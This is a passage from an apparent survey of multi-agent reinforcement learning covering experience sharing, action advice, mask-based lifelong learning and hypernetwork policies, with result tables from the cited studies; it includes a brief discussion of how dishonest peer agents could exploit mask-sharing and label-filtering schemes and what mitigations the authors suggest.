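Christianos and colleagues chose tasks where rewards are rare. In the predator–prey task, no predator is rewarded unless at least two of the three are next to the prey. In the warehouse task, robots fetch requested shelves but see only the 3 × 3 area around them, and a robot earns a reward of 1 for each delivery it makes. The table gives scores after training, averaged over five runs. Foraging scores are the fraction of food collected, and warehouse scores are the number of deliveries in 500 steps.

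| | Independent | One shared network | SEAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator–prey | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |
| Foraging, 3 agents, large grid | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Foraging, 2 agents, always jointly | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots, 10 × 11 | 40.1 | 36.8 | 45.1 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots, 10 × 20 | 13.8 | 9.5 | 24.0 |

In all of these tasks the agents shared an environment, and in two of them an agent could get no reward by acting alone. SEAC had a small advantage in the small warehouse and a large one in the bigger warehouse, where a robot is less likely to make its first delivery by chance. On the easiest foraging task, which isn't in the table, the three methods did not differ significantly.

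The comparison also included three established methods: QMIX, MADDPG (an actor-critic method with centralised critics) and ROMA, which tries to learn roles. MADDPG scored 2.04 on predator–prey, matching SEAC, and QMIX scored 0.79 on joint foraging, though its results varied widely between runs. All three delivered almost nothing in either warehouse. No method learned to win a StarCraft battle when the reward came only at the end, and the marines trained with SEAC learned to run away.

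Extra data seems to explain only part of SEAC's gain. In a team of four, each SEAC agent trains on four times as many records as an independent learner. In the warehouse, SEAC's scores started to rise after roughly 1/N of the steps that independent learners needed, where N is the number of robots. But the shared network also learned from every robot's data, and it ended with lower scores than SEAC. Christianos and colleagues suggest that SEAC helps because teammates improve at the same pace but can still behave differently. Among independent learners, one robot often got ahead and made so many of the deliveries that the others had little to learn from.

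Most of the importance weights stayed between 0.5 and 1.5, which means that the agents' policies remained similar and the correction was small. This helped avoid the erratic learning that very large weights cause. But because the policies were similar, the experiments provide little evidence about teams whose members need very different roles.

### Passing on only the surprises

SEAC uses each batch of experience once and then discards it. Many Q-learning methods instead keep a replay memory, a store of past transitions that the agent samples at random for training. Christianos and colleagues also tried letting every agent sample from all the agents' memories. Scores rose on a foraging task. In the warehouse, the runs varied less, but the average score did not clearly rise.

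Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2024), in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose sending much less. In their method, SUPER, each agent calculates how far a new transition departs from its own prediction:

| r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) |

Each agent sends a transition to its teammates if the transition's temporal-difference error is among the largest 10% of the agent's last 1,500 errors. This error is the size of the correction that Q-learning would make before multiplying by the learning rate. If a cook expects 2 from serving a soup and the episode ends with a reward of 10, the error is 8. The teammates add the transition to their own memories and otherwise train as before, so the agents need little communication bandwidth and no central trainer.

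The baseline used the same deep Q-learning algorithm and settings, but without sharing. In Pursuit, eight agents chase 30 randomly moving targets, and at least two agents must surround a target to catch it. In Battle, six agents fight six pre-trained opponents. In Adversarial Pursuit, eight agents try to escape four pre-trained predators and lose points whenever one tags them.

| | Training steps | No sharing | SUPER |
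|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 800,000 | 181 | 455 |
| Battle | 150,000 | −19.0 | 5.5 |
| Battle | 300,000 | 9.5 | 17.1 |
| Adversarial Pursuit | 300,000 | −720 | −506 |

SUPER also beat the baseline on three tasks from the Melting Pot collection and on a two-player version of Space Invaders. A single network shared by all agents did much worse than SUPER in Pursuit, about as well in Battle and better in Adversarial Pursuit.

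In two control experiments in Pursuit and Battle, agents that shared all their transitions, or a small random sample of them, did no better than agents that shared nothing, which shows that the choice of transitions matters. In Pursuit, agents did best when they sent between 1% and 10% of their transitions. Sending the most surprising 10% worked at least as well as random sampling that favoured more surprising transitions.

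SUPER reached high scores far sooner than SEAC, which needed about eight million steps in Pursuit to catch up. This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of sharing, because the two methods build on different algorithms, and in Pursuit even the Q-learning baseline without sharing was well ahead of SEAC at 800,000 steps.

SUPER measures the sender's prediction error, but the value of a shared experience depends on how much the receiver can learn from it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider the sender's error a reasonable substitute when the agents are interchangeable, but they don't expect it to work when the agents are entirely different. They suggest using the receiver's error instead, which the sender would need to know or estimate. A large error can also come from chance. If delivering a soup earns a reward of either 14 or 0 at random, every delivery produces a large error, and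 sharing records of past deliveries can't make the next reward more predictable.

### Old records in an agent's own memory

A replay memory creates the same problem even when agents share nothing. In Pursuit, each agent's memory held 120,000 transitions, so an agent could be learning from how its teammates behaved tens of thousands of steps earlier, even though their behaviour had since changed. SEAC avoids this because it learns only from fresh experience.

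Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues proposed two corrections in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). One uses importance weights again, but this time for the teammates' actions. The agent multiplies the loss on each old record by

π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) now / π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) when the record was made

For example, a cook may have waited by the pot 100 times when its partner brought onions with probability 0.2, a probability that has since risen to 0.9. Twenty of those tries earned a reward of 10 and eighty earned 0, so the plain average is 2. To correct it, each success gets a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and each failure 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The weighted rewards add up to 20 × 4.5 × 10 = 900 and the weights to 100, so the corrected average is 9, which matches the current expected reward of 0.9 × 10.

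The cook has to know the partner's action probabilities, both when the action was recorded and now. This is possible in centralised training but not for independent learners. The weights also multiply across teammates. If each of nine teammates is now twice as likely to take its recorded action, the combined weight is 2⁹ = 512, and a single record can dominate the update.

The other correction leaves the loss unchanged and adds a policy fingerprint to each observation. A full description of the teammates' networks would be far too large, so Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues used only two numbers: how far training had progressed and how much the agents were exploring. A cook's network can then learn that waiting was worth 2 early in training and is worth 9 now. This works if the two numbers track changes in the teammates' behaviour reasonably well.

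They tested both corrections on StarCraft marines that fight together. Fingerprints greatly improved networks without a memory of earlier observations, and importance weights helped them less. Networks with a memory gained less from either correction, because the course of a battle already shows how skilled the teammates are.

### Filters for novelty and context

Teammates can also choose what to send based on what the receiver lacks, rather than on surprise. In *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019) have each agent divide the possible situations into cells and count its records in each. After every episode, the agent asks its partner for records from cells where it has ten or fewer, and the partner sends up to 128.

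The agents learned in parallel in separate environments, each balancing a pole on its own simulated cart. An agent completed the task when it scored at least 199 out of 200 in ten consecutive episodes. Some versions used prioritised replay, where an agent trains more often on transitions with large errors. Each row of the table covers 100 results, and a failed attempt counts as 1,000 episodes.

| | Mean episodes needed | Failures |
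|---|---|---|
| One agent | 318 | 0 |
| Two agents, random records | 318 | 0 |
| Two agents, novel records | 154 | 0 |
| One agent, prioritised replay | 300 | 0 |
| Two agents, surprising records, prioritised replay | 460 | 26 |
| Two agents, surprising and novel records, prioritised replay | 207 | 5 |

With novel records, each of two agents needed about half as many episodes as one agent alone. Together, the two played about 308 episodes, nearly as many as the single agent, so the method trained two agents in roughly the number of episodes needed to train one. Larger groups brought little further improvement. The median was 254 episodes for one agent, 111 for two, 99 for four and 123 for ten.

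Random sharing didn't help here either, but sharing by surprise did harm, contrary to the results for SUPER. Souza and colleagues suspect that a constant stream of new records with top priority kept the agents from replaying older ones. SUPER's agents also used prioritised replay, so this can't be the whole explanation. The number of shared records may have mattered. Early in training, the pole falls after a few dozen steps, so 128 borrowed records could easily outnumber the agent's own from that episode. In Pursuit, by contrast, seven teammates who each send 10% of their records supply fewer than the agent collects itself.

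When agents interact, a record from an unfamiliar situation may also come from unfamiliar partners, so novelty alone isn't enough for choosing which records to share. *Context-Based Concurrent Experience Sharing in Multiagent Systems* (Garant, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) filters for similar local conditions instead. Its agents form a square network of up to 729 nodes. Tasks arrive at some nodes, and each agent either does a task itself or passes it to a neighbour. When tasks arrive at the border, agents there should pass them inwards, while agents in the centre should accept them. A central agent that learned from a border agent's records would pass on tasks it should do itself.

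Supervisors collect the agents' records, usually every 115 steps, and summarise each agent's context with a few averages, such as its workload relative to its neighbours' and the rate at which those neighbours receive tasks. They group agents with similar summaries and pass records between agents in the same group. These agents need not have similar policies or Q-values, which can differ simply because one agent has had less practice.

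Garant and colleagues measured the time from a task's creation to its completion and added up how far it exceeded the best level that any version reached. With 100 agents, sharing cut this total by almost half under a single supervisor and by about 30% under nine supervisors, who each see only their own part of the network. The reduction with nine supervisors grew with the network, reaching 40% with 729 agents.

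They also added noise to the context summaries until the summaries carried no information. Sharing then made no difference on average, but individual results ranged from half the original total to double it. Negative transfer was therefore about as likely as a benefit when the supervisors matched agents blindly. Much longer reporting intervals also reduced the gains, because an agent's surroundings could change within one interval, and the supervisor then mixed records from different conditions.

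### Action advice

An agent that follows a teammate's advice sees the result in its own position and with its own partners, so it learns from its own experience. The advice may still be bad, but the agent finds out. However, the adviser has to be available when the agent acts, and each exchange covers only one action, whereas teammates can wait until the end of an episode to share records.

Researchers usually limit how much advice a teacher can give, since communication takes resources and a student who is always told what to do learns little about the alternatives. In Torrey and Taylor's *Teaching on a Budget* (2013), a trained teacher watches a single student and can give only a fixed number of suggestions. Under one of their rules, the teacher gives advice when the choice of action matters most, judged by the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in the current state. If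 these are 12 and 4, a mistake could lower the expected return by 8, whereas if they are 12 and 11.5, advice would make little difference. They tested this on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to get up a hill, and on Pac-Man. Both tasks have one learner, so the results show that a teacher with a limited budget can help, but not how advice works within a team.

In *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Da Silva, Glatt and Costa did without a trained teacher. All agents started as beginners, and each had one budget for asking for advice and another for giving it. An agent was more likely to ask in a state it had rarely visited, and a teammate answered only if it was confident enough in its own estimate. Advice improved the agents' learning in simulated robot football. An agent can therefore give useful advice before it is good at the whole task,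 provided it knows something its teammate doesn't.

The main weakness of such a scheme is that it relies on confidence. A cook that has often stood by the pot may be confident about waiting there only because its own partner is reliable, and neither visit counts nor the gap between Q-values can show this.

### Expert-free online transfer

Castagna (2025) points out in *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that advice, especially from a fixed teacher, can go out of date as the student improves. It may then override better actions that the student has found or keep the student from looking for them. Castagna's method, EF-OnTL, shares records instead of advice and selects a source for each transfer. The source can be the agent with the lowest average uncertainty about its stored records or the one with the best recent performance. The receiving agent can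 then pick the records where its own uncertainty exceeds the source's by the most. This takes into account what the receiver still has to learn, which SUPER's rule does not.

Each agent estimates its uncertainty with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first network's output for the transitions that the agent experiences. The prediction error becomes small for familiar transitions and stays large for unfamiliar ones, so it serves as a measure of uncertainty. Earlier versions of this technique used only the state, while Castagna's also uses the action, the reward and the next state. It can therefore detect when an action is unfamiliar even though the state is familiar.

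Castagna tested the method on pole balancing, where agents learn side by side, and on three tasks where they share an environment: a predator–prey game with several teams, simulated robot football and a ride-sharing simulation. In the main comparisons, the transfer budget was 5,000 records for pole balancing, 500 for predator–prey and 100 for football. The method matched or outperformed the other transfer methods tested, including two that give advice based on confidence. The improvement was modest in the simple environments and much larger in the complex ones.

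## Experiments in which agents learn different tasks and exchange skills

In the experiments on shared experience and advice, the agents mostly had the same task. Here, each agent learns a sequence of tasks, which researchers call lifelong or continual learning. For example, one cook might learn soup, then salad, then bread, while a cook in another kitchen learns other dishes or the same ones in a different order. Each cook has to remember earlier dishes and can ask, before starting a new one, whether anyone else has learned it. In the main experiments, the agents exchange learned parts of a neural network rather than records of what happened.

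### Forgetting and averaging

A neural network that learns a second task often loses its ability to do the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Training on the new task changes whichever weights reduce the error on that task, even if the first task depends on them. For example, a network with a single weight w might send a cook left if w is positive and right if w is negative. If making soup requires w = 1 and making salad requires w = −1, a network trained on soup and then on salad can no longer make soup.

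Ben-Iwhiwhu, Nath and colleagues (2022), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks*, group the remedies into three families. Memory methods store old examples and rehearse them. Consolidation methods discourage changes to important weights. The best known is elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the earlier task, Fᵢ estimates how much that task depends on the weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With only one weight, EWC can preserve what the agent learned about soup only by preventing it from learning salad. The third family, parameter isolation, gives each task its own parameters, so learning one task doesn't change the parameters used for the other.

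Averaging creates a similar conflict between agents. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a network on their own data and regularly average the weights. If one cook has w = 1 and another has w = −1, the average is 0, which is useless for both dishes.

In practice the damage can be mild. In *Distributed Continual Learning*, Le, Hussing and Eaton (2024) trained groups of agents on image-classification tasks from three different collections. Averaging whole networks reduced the mean accuracy over the course of training from 87.7% to 86.8%, but final accuracy stayed at 86.6%. On a single, harder collection, averaging raised final accuracy from 63.1% to 67.1%. Agents whose networks were made of reusable modules gained more by sending each other individual modules than by averaging whole networks. On the harder collection, sending modules raised their final accuracy from 70.0% to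 76.8%, while averaging raised it to 71.0%. Sending modules also produced about seven times as much improvement per number sent as the next best method.

### One network, many masks

Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues brought an isolation method from image classification to reinforcement learning. The agent starts with a network whose weights are random and never change. For each task, it learns a score for every connection, and only connections with a positive score are on. This on/off pattern is the task's modulating mask.

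Suppose three connections have weights 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, and each receives an input of 1. A mask that keeps the first and third gives an output of 1.1, while a mask that keeps the second and third gives −0.2. The same weights can therefore make the cook move left for one dish and right for another. Since training changes only the current task's scores, the agent can't forget earlier tasks, but it has to store a mask for each task.

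Old masks can also help with new tasks. The agent combines their scores with those of a new mask:

S = β_new S_new + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + …

The β weights sum to 1, and the agent learns them separately for each layer, along with the new scores. If a connection has a score of 2 in an old task's mask and −1 in the new mask, equal weights produce 0.5 and the connection stays on. If the new mask's weight rises to 0.8, the result is −0.4 and the connection switches off. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues found that combining masks this way sped up learning and solved some tasks with very rare rewards that their agents couldn't learn from scratch.

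### Asking peers for masks

Nath, Peridis and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks*, let agents fetch masks from each other. Their system, L2D2-C, has no central controller, and all agents start with the same fixed network. An agent looks for help when its task changes, and again after a set period of learning alone:

1. It sends every reachable peer the number of its task and its own recent performance.
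2. Peers that have met this task and perform at least 10% better reply with their performance.
3. The agent asks the peer with the highest reported performance for its mask.
4. That peer sends the mask's scores, and the agent builds them into its own policy and continues training.

An agent that scores 0.5 would get a reply from a peer that scores 0.8 but not from one that scores 0.52. The number of queries grows quadratically with the number of agents, but the number of masks, which are much larger, grows only linearly. A mask of ones and zeros would take 1/32 of the space of a network with 32-bit weights. Nath and colleagues sent the full mask scores instead, so the receiver could keep training them.

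Nath and colleagues tested the system in two environments. In the CT-graph, an agent walks through a tree of small images and gets a reward of 1 only at one end point. The end point differs between tasks, so the right turn in one can be wrong in another. Each agent had 64 learning periods of 12,800 steps, each with a random task from a set of 16. In Minigrid, where agents find their way past walls, there were three tasks and 12 periods of 102,400 steps. They compared groups of one, four and twelve agents, with five runs each. To measure each group's performance, they tested a separate agent that fetched masks from the group but never learned or answered queries.

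On the 16 CT-graph tasks, a group of n agents scored up to about n times as much as a single agent early on, though the single agent slowly caught up. The group reached most performance levels above about 30% of the maximum more than n times as fast. Twelve agents collect twelve times as much experience as one, so a twelvefold speed-up only means that they wasted little of it. The gain was smaller with three tasks, but the group of twelve avoided the poor solutions in which the single agent and the group of four got stuck.

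The comparison with other algorithms was much smaller. Two L2D2-C agents learned a sequence of tasks alongside these baselines:

- two workers using DD-PPO, a distributed form of PPO
- two workers using IMPALA, in which workers collect experience for a central learner
- one agent using PPO
- one agent using PPO with EWC, in versions with one output layer and with a separate output layer for each task

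DD-PPO, IMPALA and plain PPO learned quickly but lost their skills when the task changed. PPO with EWC and separate output layers did best among the baselines. None of the baselines combined protection against forgetting with sharing, so the results show that the combination is useful but not that masks are the best way to achieve it.

Nath and colleagues also cancelled queries at random in a group of twelve agents with 16 tasks. The table gives averages per agent.

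| Queries cancelled | Queries sent | Masks transferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,706 | 28.4 |
| 50% | 1,356 | 27.5 |
| 75% | 674 | 25.0 |
| 95% | 136 | 15.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Test performance did not drop significantly until communication stopped completely. Only about one query in a hundred led to a transfer even with perfect connections, and an agent that missed a reply continued learning and asked again later. The drop without communication is also the best evidence that the exchange itself helps, because that group had just as many agents and as much practice. A long outage that cuts off the only agent with a particular skill could do more harm than random cancellations.

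### Asking peers for answers

Agents can also request answers instead of skills, which removes the need for a common network. *Distributed Multi-Agent Lifelong Learning* (Tarale, Rietman and Siegelmann, 2025) tested this on image classification with a system called PEEPLL. One agent had learned five classes of image and was then shown new classes without labels. When it was unsure about an image, it queried 19 peers. Each peer had learned five to ten classes and classified them with 75–85% accuracy.

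A peer replies only if it is confident enough. Its confidence score combines how evenly its prediction is spread over the classes with two measures of how closely the image resembles stored examples of the predicted class. The learner rejects a label if any peer that has stored examples of that class disagrees, then picks the remaining label whose supporters have the highest average confidence.

| | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet |
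|---|---|---|
| Correct labels before filtering | 55% | 73% |
| Correct labels after filtering | 84% | 92% |
| Final accuracy, labels from peers | 31.3% | 26.1% |
| Final accuracy, true labels | 29.2% | 24.8% |

The PEEPLL agent learned from its peers' imperfect labels, yet it beat a standard lifelong learner that received only correct ones. Tarale and colleagues suggest that wrong labels often belong to similar classes that come up later, so the mistakes help the agent learn those classes. But the two learners also managed their memories differently, so the result doesn't show that learning from peers works better than learning from true labels. The PEEPLL agent replaced stored examples when it received more confident answers, and without this rule its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 21.7%.

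In reinforcement learning, asking for advice on which action to take is the equivalent of asking for a label. Advice is harder to filter than labels by comparing replies, because several actions may be equally good and the best one can depend on what a partner will do next.

### The collective-AI programme

Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024) describe the larger ambition behind this work in *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*. They propose networks of independent agents that learn throughout their lives on their own devices and request knowledge from each other when they need it. They expect such a collective to learn many tasks faster than one agent, keep adding to its knowledge, and survive the loss of members because different agents hold different skills. Possible uses include spacecraft, where messages to and from Mars take 6 to 40 minutes, and cyber-defence,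 where one device could pass on its response to a new attack.

By 2024, researchers had tested parts of this idea. *Multi-Agent Distributed Lifelong Learning for Collective Knowledge Acquisition*, by Rostami, Kolouri and colleagues, had extended lifelong learning from one agent to a network, using simpler models than today's deep networks. L2D2-C had shown that agents could exchange masks, and other groups had shared stored experience between systems that locate anatomical landmarks in medical images. But many related extensions of federated learning still relied on a central server. Soltoggio and colleagues illustrated the expected benefits with invented learning curves and had no established measures for continual growth or the value of diverse knowledge. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme on the subject that also funded L2D2-C, PEEPLL and the work on modules, so much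 of the evidence comes from one research community.

A later system, MOSAIC, does without task numbers and compares tasks using the agents' experience of them (*Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems*, Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2025). An agent takes 128 records, each containing a state, an action and a reward, and finds the closest overall match between them and 50 fixed reference points that all agents use. The result is a list of numbers that describes the task. An agent requests a peer's mask if the cosine similarity of their lists is above 0.5 and the peer earns a higher reward.

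The agent then combines the masks as before, but the initial weights depend on its performance r, which ranges from 0 to 1. It gives its own mask a weight of 0.5 + 0.5r and divides the rest equally among the masks it received. An agent with r = 0.2 that receives four masks gives its own a weight of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1.

Each MOSAIC agent had a different task. The table gives the highest total return over all tasks.

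| | Agents | No exchange | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT-graph | 28 | 9.6 | 26.0 |
| MiniHack | 14 | 3.96 | 9.04 |
| MiniGrid | 14 | 10.78 | 11.67 |

The CT-graph tasks came in four groups, each ranging from easy to extremely hard. In the hardest tasks, a random agent finds the reward about eight times in a billion attempts. Agents with easy tasks succeeded first, and their masks then helped agents with harder tasks in the same group. On average, 18 of the 28 tasks remained unsolved without exchange, and two with it. In MiniGrid, the final gain from exchange was small because agents could solve most tasks alone, but exchange cut the time to reach 75% of the maximum from 291 iterations to 119.

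MOSAIC's agents learned only one task each, so these experiments didn't test forgetting. Nath, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) returned to sequences of tasks in *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation*, but with a single agent that reuses its own old masks. Their method, AMSC, uses task similarity to select masks and weight them. On 28 CT-graph tasks, its average normalised performance during learning was 0.94, compared with 0.81 for MOSAIC's selection rule and 0.22 for learning each task from scratch. On 16 MiniGrid tasks, AMSC scored 0.73 and learning from scratch scored 0.23, while MOSAIC's rule caused negative transfer. In simulated robot control, weights based on similarity worked worse than learned weights.

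None of L2D2-C, MOSAIC and AMSC tests the whole programme. L2D2-C has several agents that learn sequences of tasks, but it must be given task numbers. MOSAIC has several agents and recognises related tasks, but it has no task sequences. AMSC has only one agent.

### A common network, related tasks and trustworthy peers

A mask is a list of connections to keep, so it is useless to an agent with different underlying weights. This excludes many possible partners, and the fixed network may also limit how complex the skills can become. The modules that Le and colleagues tested are less restrictive, because agents with different networks can exchange them as long as the parts fit together. Agents that use the same large language model could similarly exchange small add-on modules, and language-model agents can also exchange written notes.

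When Nath and colleagues removed MOSAIC's similarity test, which identifies related tasks, the total return on the CT-graph fell from 26.0 to 20.1. Removing the performance test hardly changed the final return, at 25.6, but the agents took almost twice as long to reach half the maximum. The two tests support each other, because poorly trained agents can produce misleadingly similar descriptions of different tasks. However, the performance test compares raw rewards, so it can mislead when tasks have different reward scales. If the reward for success is 100 on one task and 1 on another, a poor agent on the first looks better than an excellent agent on the second.

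AMSC has a different problem with unfamiliar tasks. It ranks old masks relative to each other, and their weights always add up to 1 before it mixes in the new mask. So once it starts reusing masks, it selects at least one even if none is relevant, and the selected masks together get at least half the total weight.

The least tested assumption is that peers are honest. L2D2-C chooses the peer that reports the highest performance, so a faulty or malicious agent that always reports a perfect score could supply its mask every time. PEEPLL's filter compares several answers, but Tarale and colleagues tested it with imperfect peers, not deceptive ones. An attacker could even use the filter's veto to block every correct answer, by claiming to have examples of every class and always disagreeing.

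Soltoggio and colleagues assume that agents don't deceive each other, but they recognise the danger and suggest using small groups of trusted agents or testing knowledge before using it. An L2D2-C agent could try a new mask for a few episodes and discard it if the reward falls. This does little harm in a simulator but is risky on a real robot, and it wouldn't reveal a mask that fails only in rare situations. Repairing the damage later may be difficult, because MOSAIC merges received masks into the agent's own before it adds new ones, and other agents may already have copied the result. Masks from honest agents can also be disruptive. When MOSAIC gave the agent's own mask a fixed weight of 0.5, performance dropped sharply after each exchange and then recovered.

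### From exchanging skills to working together

Nearly all these agents work in separate copies of an environment, where a peer's learning can give an agent a better mask but doesn't change the effects of the agent's actions. The agents don't have to divide a team reward or settle on different roles, so the experiments avoid most of the difficulties of cooperation.

In a shared kitchen, a mask would have the same weakness as a teammate's records, because a habit such as waiting by the pot may work only with the sender's partner. If both cooks fetch the mask with the highest reported score, they may also end up doing the same job. They could not detect either problem from the task number or the sender's performance.

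*Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) comes closer to a shared environment by modelling tiny robots that move through one space, compare rewards with their neighbours and tend to copy the policies of those that do better. Its equations track the population's average policy and how much individual policies vary around it. But the robots all learn to reach the same collective state, so the model doesn't cover agents that bring different skills to a team.

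An experiment on that question could train cooks separately on different dishes, then put them in one kitchen and compare how they do with and without exchanging masks. It would have to measure both the team reward and each cook's skill, and include partners whose habits differ from those of the partners used to train the masks.

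## Experiments on learned roles and shared networks

A neural network shared by several agents learns from all their experience, but it gives agents with the same input the same action probabilities, so they can duplicate each other's work. Sharing a network works well when identical behaviour suits the task, but badly when specialists would do better.

### A game that pays for different actions

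Suppose two cooks choose at the same moment between fetching onions and fetching a dish. The team gets 1 if they choose different jobs and 0 if they choose the same one. Both see the same kitchen, and a shared network makes each cook fetch onions with probability p. If they choose independently, the probability that their jobs differ is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

Two cooks who share a policy succeed at most half the time, when each is equally likely to fetch onions or a dish. A larger network or more training can't raise this limit, because both cooks would still draw their actions from the same probabilities. Two cooks with separate policies can succeed every time, because one can always fetch onions and the other always a dish.

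This limit disappears when the cooks receive different inputs, as with the sensor in Multi-goal-capture, or when one cook stands nearer the onions. Memory also helps, because the cooks can choose jobs at random until their choices differ and then each repeat their own last choice. Over ten rounds, cooks using this strategy fail only about once on average.

Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this game with n agents and n actions in *HyperMARL*. An agent earns 1/k if k agents, including itself, chose its action. With two agents, each therefore gets 0.5 instead of 0 when they match, and the best shared policy averages 0.75. In the opposite game, agents earn the most when they all choose the same action. Each game lasted ten steps, and the agents saw everyone's previous actions, but without a label an agent couldn't tell which one was its own. The table gives average rewards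 over ten runs.

| | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Different actions pay** | | | | |
| Separate networks | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| One shared network | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Shared network with labels | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| **Same actions pay** | | | | |
| Separate networks | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| One shared network | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
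| Shared network with labels | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The plain shared network scored perfectly when agents were rewarded for choosing the same action. When they were rewarded for choosing different actions, it scored exactly what a team would get if all its members chose the same action. Separate networks did best in this second game, but their lead is weak evidence that they learned to coordinate well. Agents picking actions at random would average 0.75, 0.68, 0.66 and 0.64 for the four team sizes, so sixteen separate networks did no better than chance. The shared network with labels did worse than chance at every team size, which is surprising because labels should have solved the problem.

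### Agent labels and conflicting gradients

An agent label is an extra input that identifies the agent, such as (1, 0) for cook A and (0, 1) for cook B. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this standard fix by adding a label to each observation so that roles can differ. Different prompts can do the same for language-model agents with the same weights. With labels, one network can represent "A fetches onions, B fetches a dish". The network still has to learn this division of labour, and the agents' updates may interfere with each other.

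Suppose a very small network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and a higher total makes fetching onions more probable. Both cooks observe the same number, 1, and their labels make A's full input (1, 1, 0) and B's (1, 0, 1). If A should fetch onions and B shouldn't, training on A's experience moves the three weights in the direction (1, 1, 0), and training on B's moves them in the direction (−1, 0, −1). The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For these two directions it is −0.5. It would be −0.9 with nine shared observations instead of one, and 0 with labels alone.

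In this example the opposing pushes cancel, and the label weights still move in the right direction. In a deeper network, observations and labels mix in the hidden layers, so the conflict can do more damage. Tessera and colleagues measured negative similarities between the agents' gradients in the game that rewards different actions. When they removed the observations and kept only the labels, the similarities rose to nearly zero and the scores improved at every team size. In a one-shot version of the game, with no previous actions to observe, the network with labels stayed close to the best possible score as the team grew.

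Most tasks need observations, and conflict may not be the main problem in all of them. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines a related case, where one policy handles several phases of a task. It attributes the shared policy's difficulties mainly to "gradient dilution". If the gradients of M phases are perpendicular, they don't conflict, but their average has a cosine similarity of only 1/√M with each of them. The measured similarity fell from 0.675 with two phases to 0.195 with twenty, close to that formula. Techniques that remove conflicts between gradients didn't close the gap between the shared policy and separate policies.

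The two explanations are compatible. Agents that see the same thing but need different actions push the same weights in opposite directions, whereas phases that involve different situations may mostly affect different weights. In both studies, giving the shared network more parameters did not solve the problem.

### A network that writes the agents' networks

Tessera and colleagues wanted to keep the observations without mixing them with the labels. Their method, HyperMARL, uses a hypernetwork, which is a network whose output is the weights of another network. The hypernetwork h receives only a description eᵢ of agent i, either a label or a short list of learned numbers, and produces that agent's weights:

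θᵢ = h(eᵢ)

The agent's own network then uses these weights to turn observations into actions. In the simplest version, θᵢ = b + Wᵢ, where all agents share b and Wᵢ is specific to agent i. If a weight should be 1 for cook A and −1 for cook B, b can be 0 and the individual parts can be 1 and −1. If both cooks need 1, b can be 1 and the individual parts can be 0. Without b, this version would be equivalent to training separate networks. A more flexible version puts hidden layers between the description and the weights.

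The hypernetwork's update is a sum over agents:

Σ JᵢZᵢ

Zᵢ is the ordinary policy gradient for agent i's weights, averaged over its experience, and Jᵢ describes how a change in the hypernetwork would change those weights. Because Jᵢ is constant within a batch, averaging out each agent's noise before multiplying by Jᵢ, which Tessera and colleagues stress, gives the same result as averaging afterwards. The benefit must therefore come from keeping the observations out of Jᵢ. Their own test supports this, since performance fell on both tasks they tried when they also fed observations into the hypernetwork.

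They compared HyperMARL with other methods in 22 scenarios with two to thirty agents. In Blind-Particle Spread, each agent has a colour and must go to the landmark of that colour. It can't see its own colour or anyone else's, so it has to learn from rewards where an agent with its label should go. The scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better. The third row shows SePS, which groups similar agents before training and gives each group its own network.

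| | 15 agents, 3 colours | 30 agents, 3 colours | 30 agents, 5 colours | 30 agents, 5 colours, unequal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | −217 | −415 | −403 | −411 |
| Shared network with labels | −228 | −430 | −835 | −781 |
| SePS | −202 | −407 | −422 | −412 |
| HyperMARL | −191 | −398 | −418 | −390 |

Labels were nearly good enough for three roles but not for five. HyperMARL's lead over SePS was within the margin of error in every column, so its main advantage in that comparison is that it doesn't need the grouping stage.

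In the Dispersion task, four agents start together and should each collect different food. HyperMARL performed as well as separate networks, while shared networks with labels did worse, even with twice as much training. In a simulated humanoid with 17 joints, each controlled by its own agent, HyperMARL was the only method with a shared policy network that learned reliably. In a navigation task with frequent rewards, shared networks with labels did well enough with two or four agents, but HyperMARL did better with eight. HyperMARL also matched shared networks in StarCraft-style battles where identical behaviour works well, so it doesn't force agents to specialise.

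HyperMARL needs more parameters than separate networks when the team is small, though their number hardly grows as agents join. Its performance can also depend heavily on the length of the agent descriptions. In one setting of a 20-agent battle, the win rate was 33% with descriptions of four numbers and 12% with 64. Tessera and colleagues suggest that shorter descriptions make it easier for agents to learn the same behaviour, which suited that battle.

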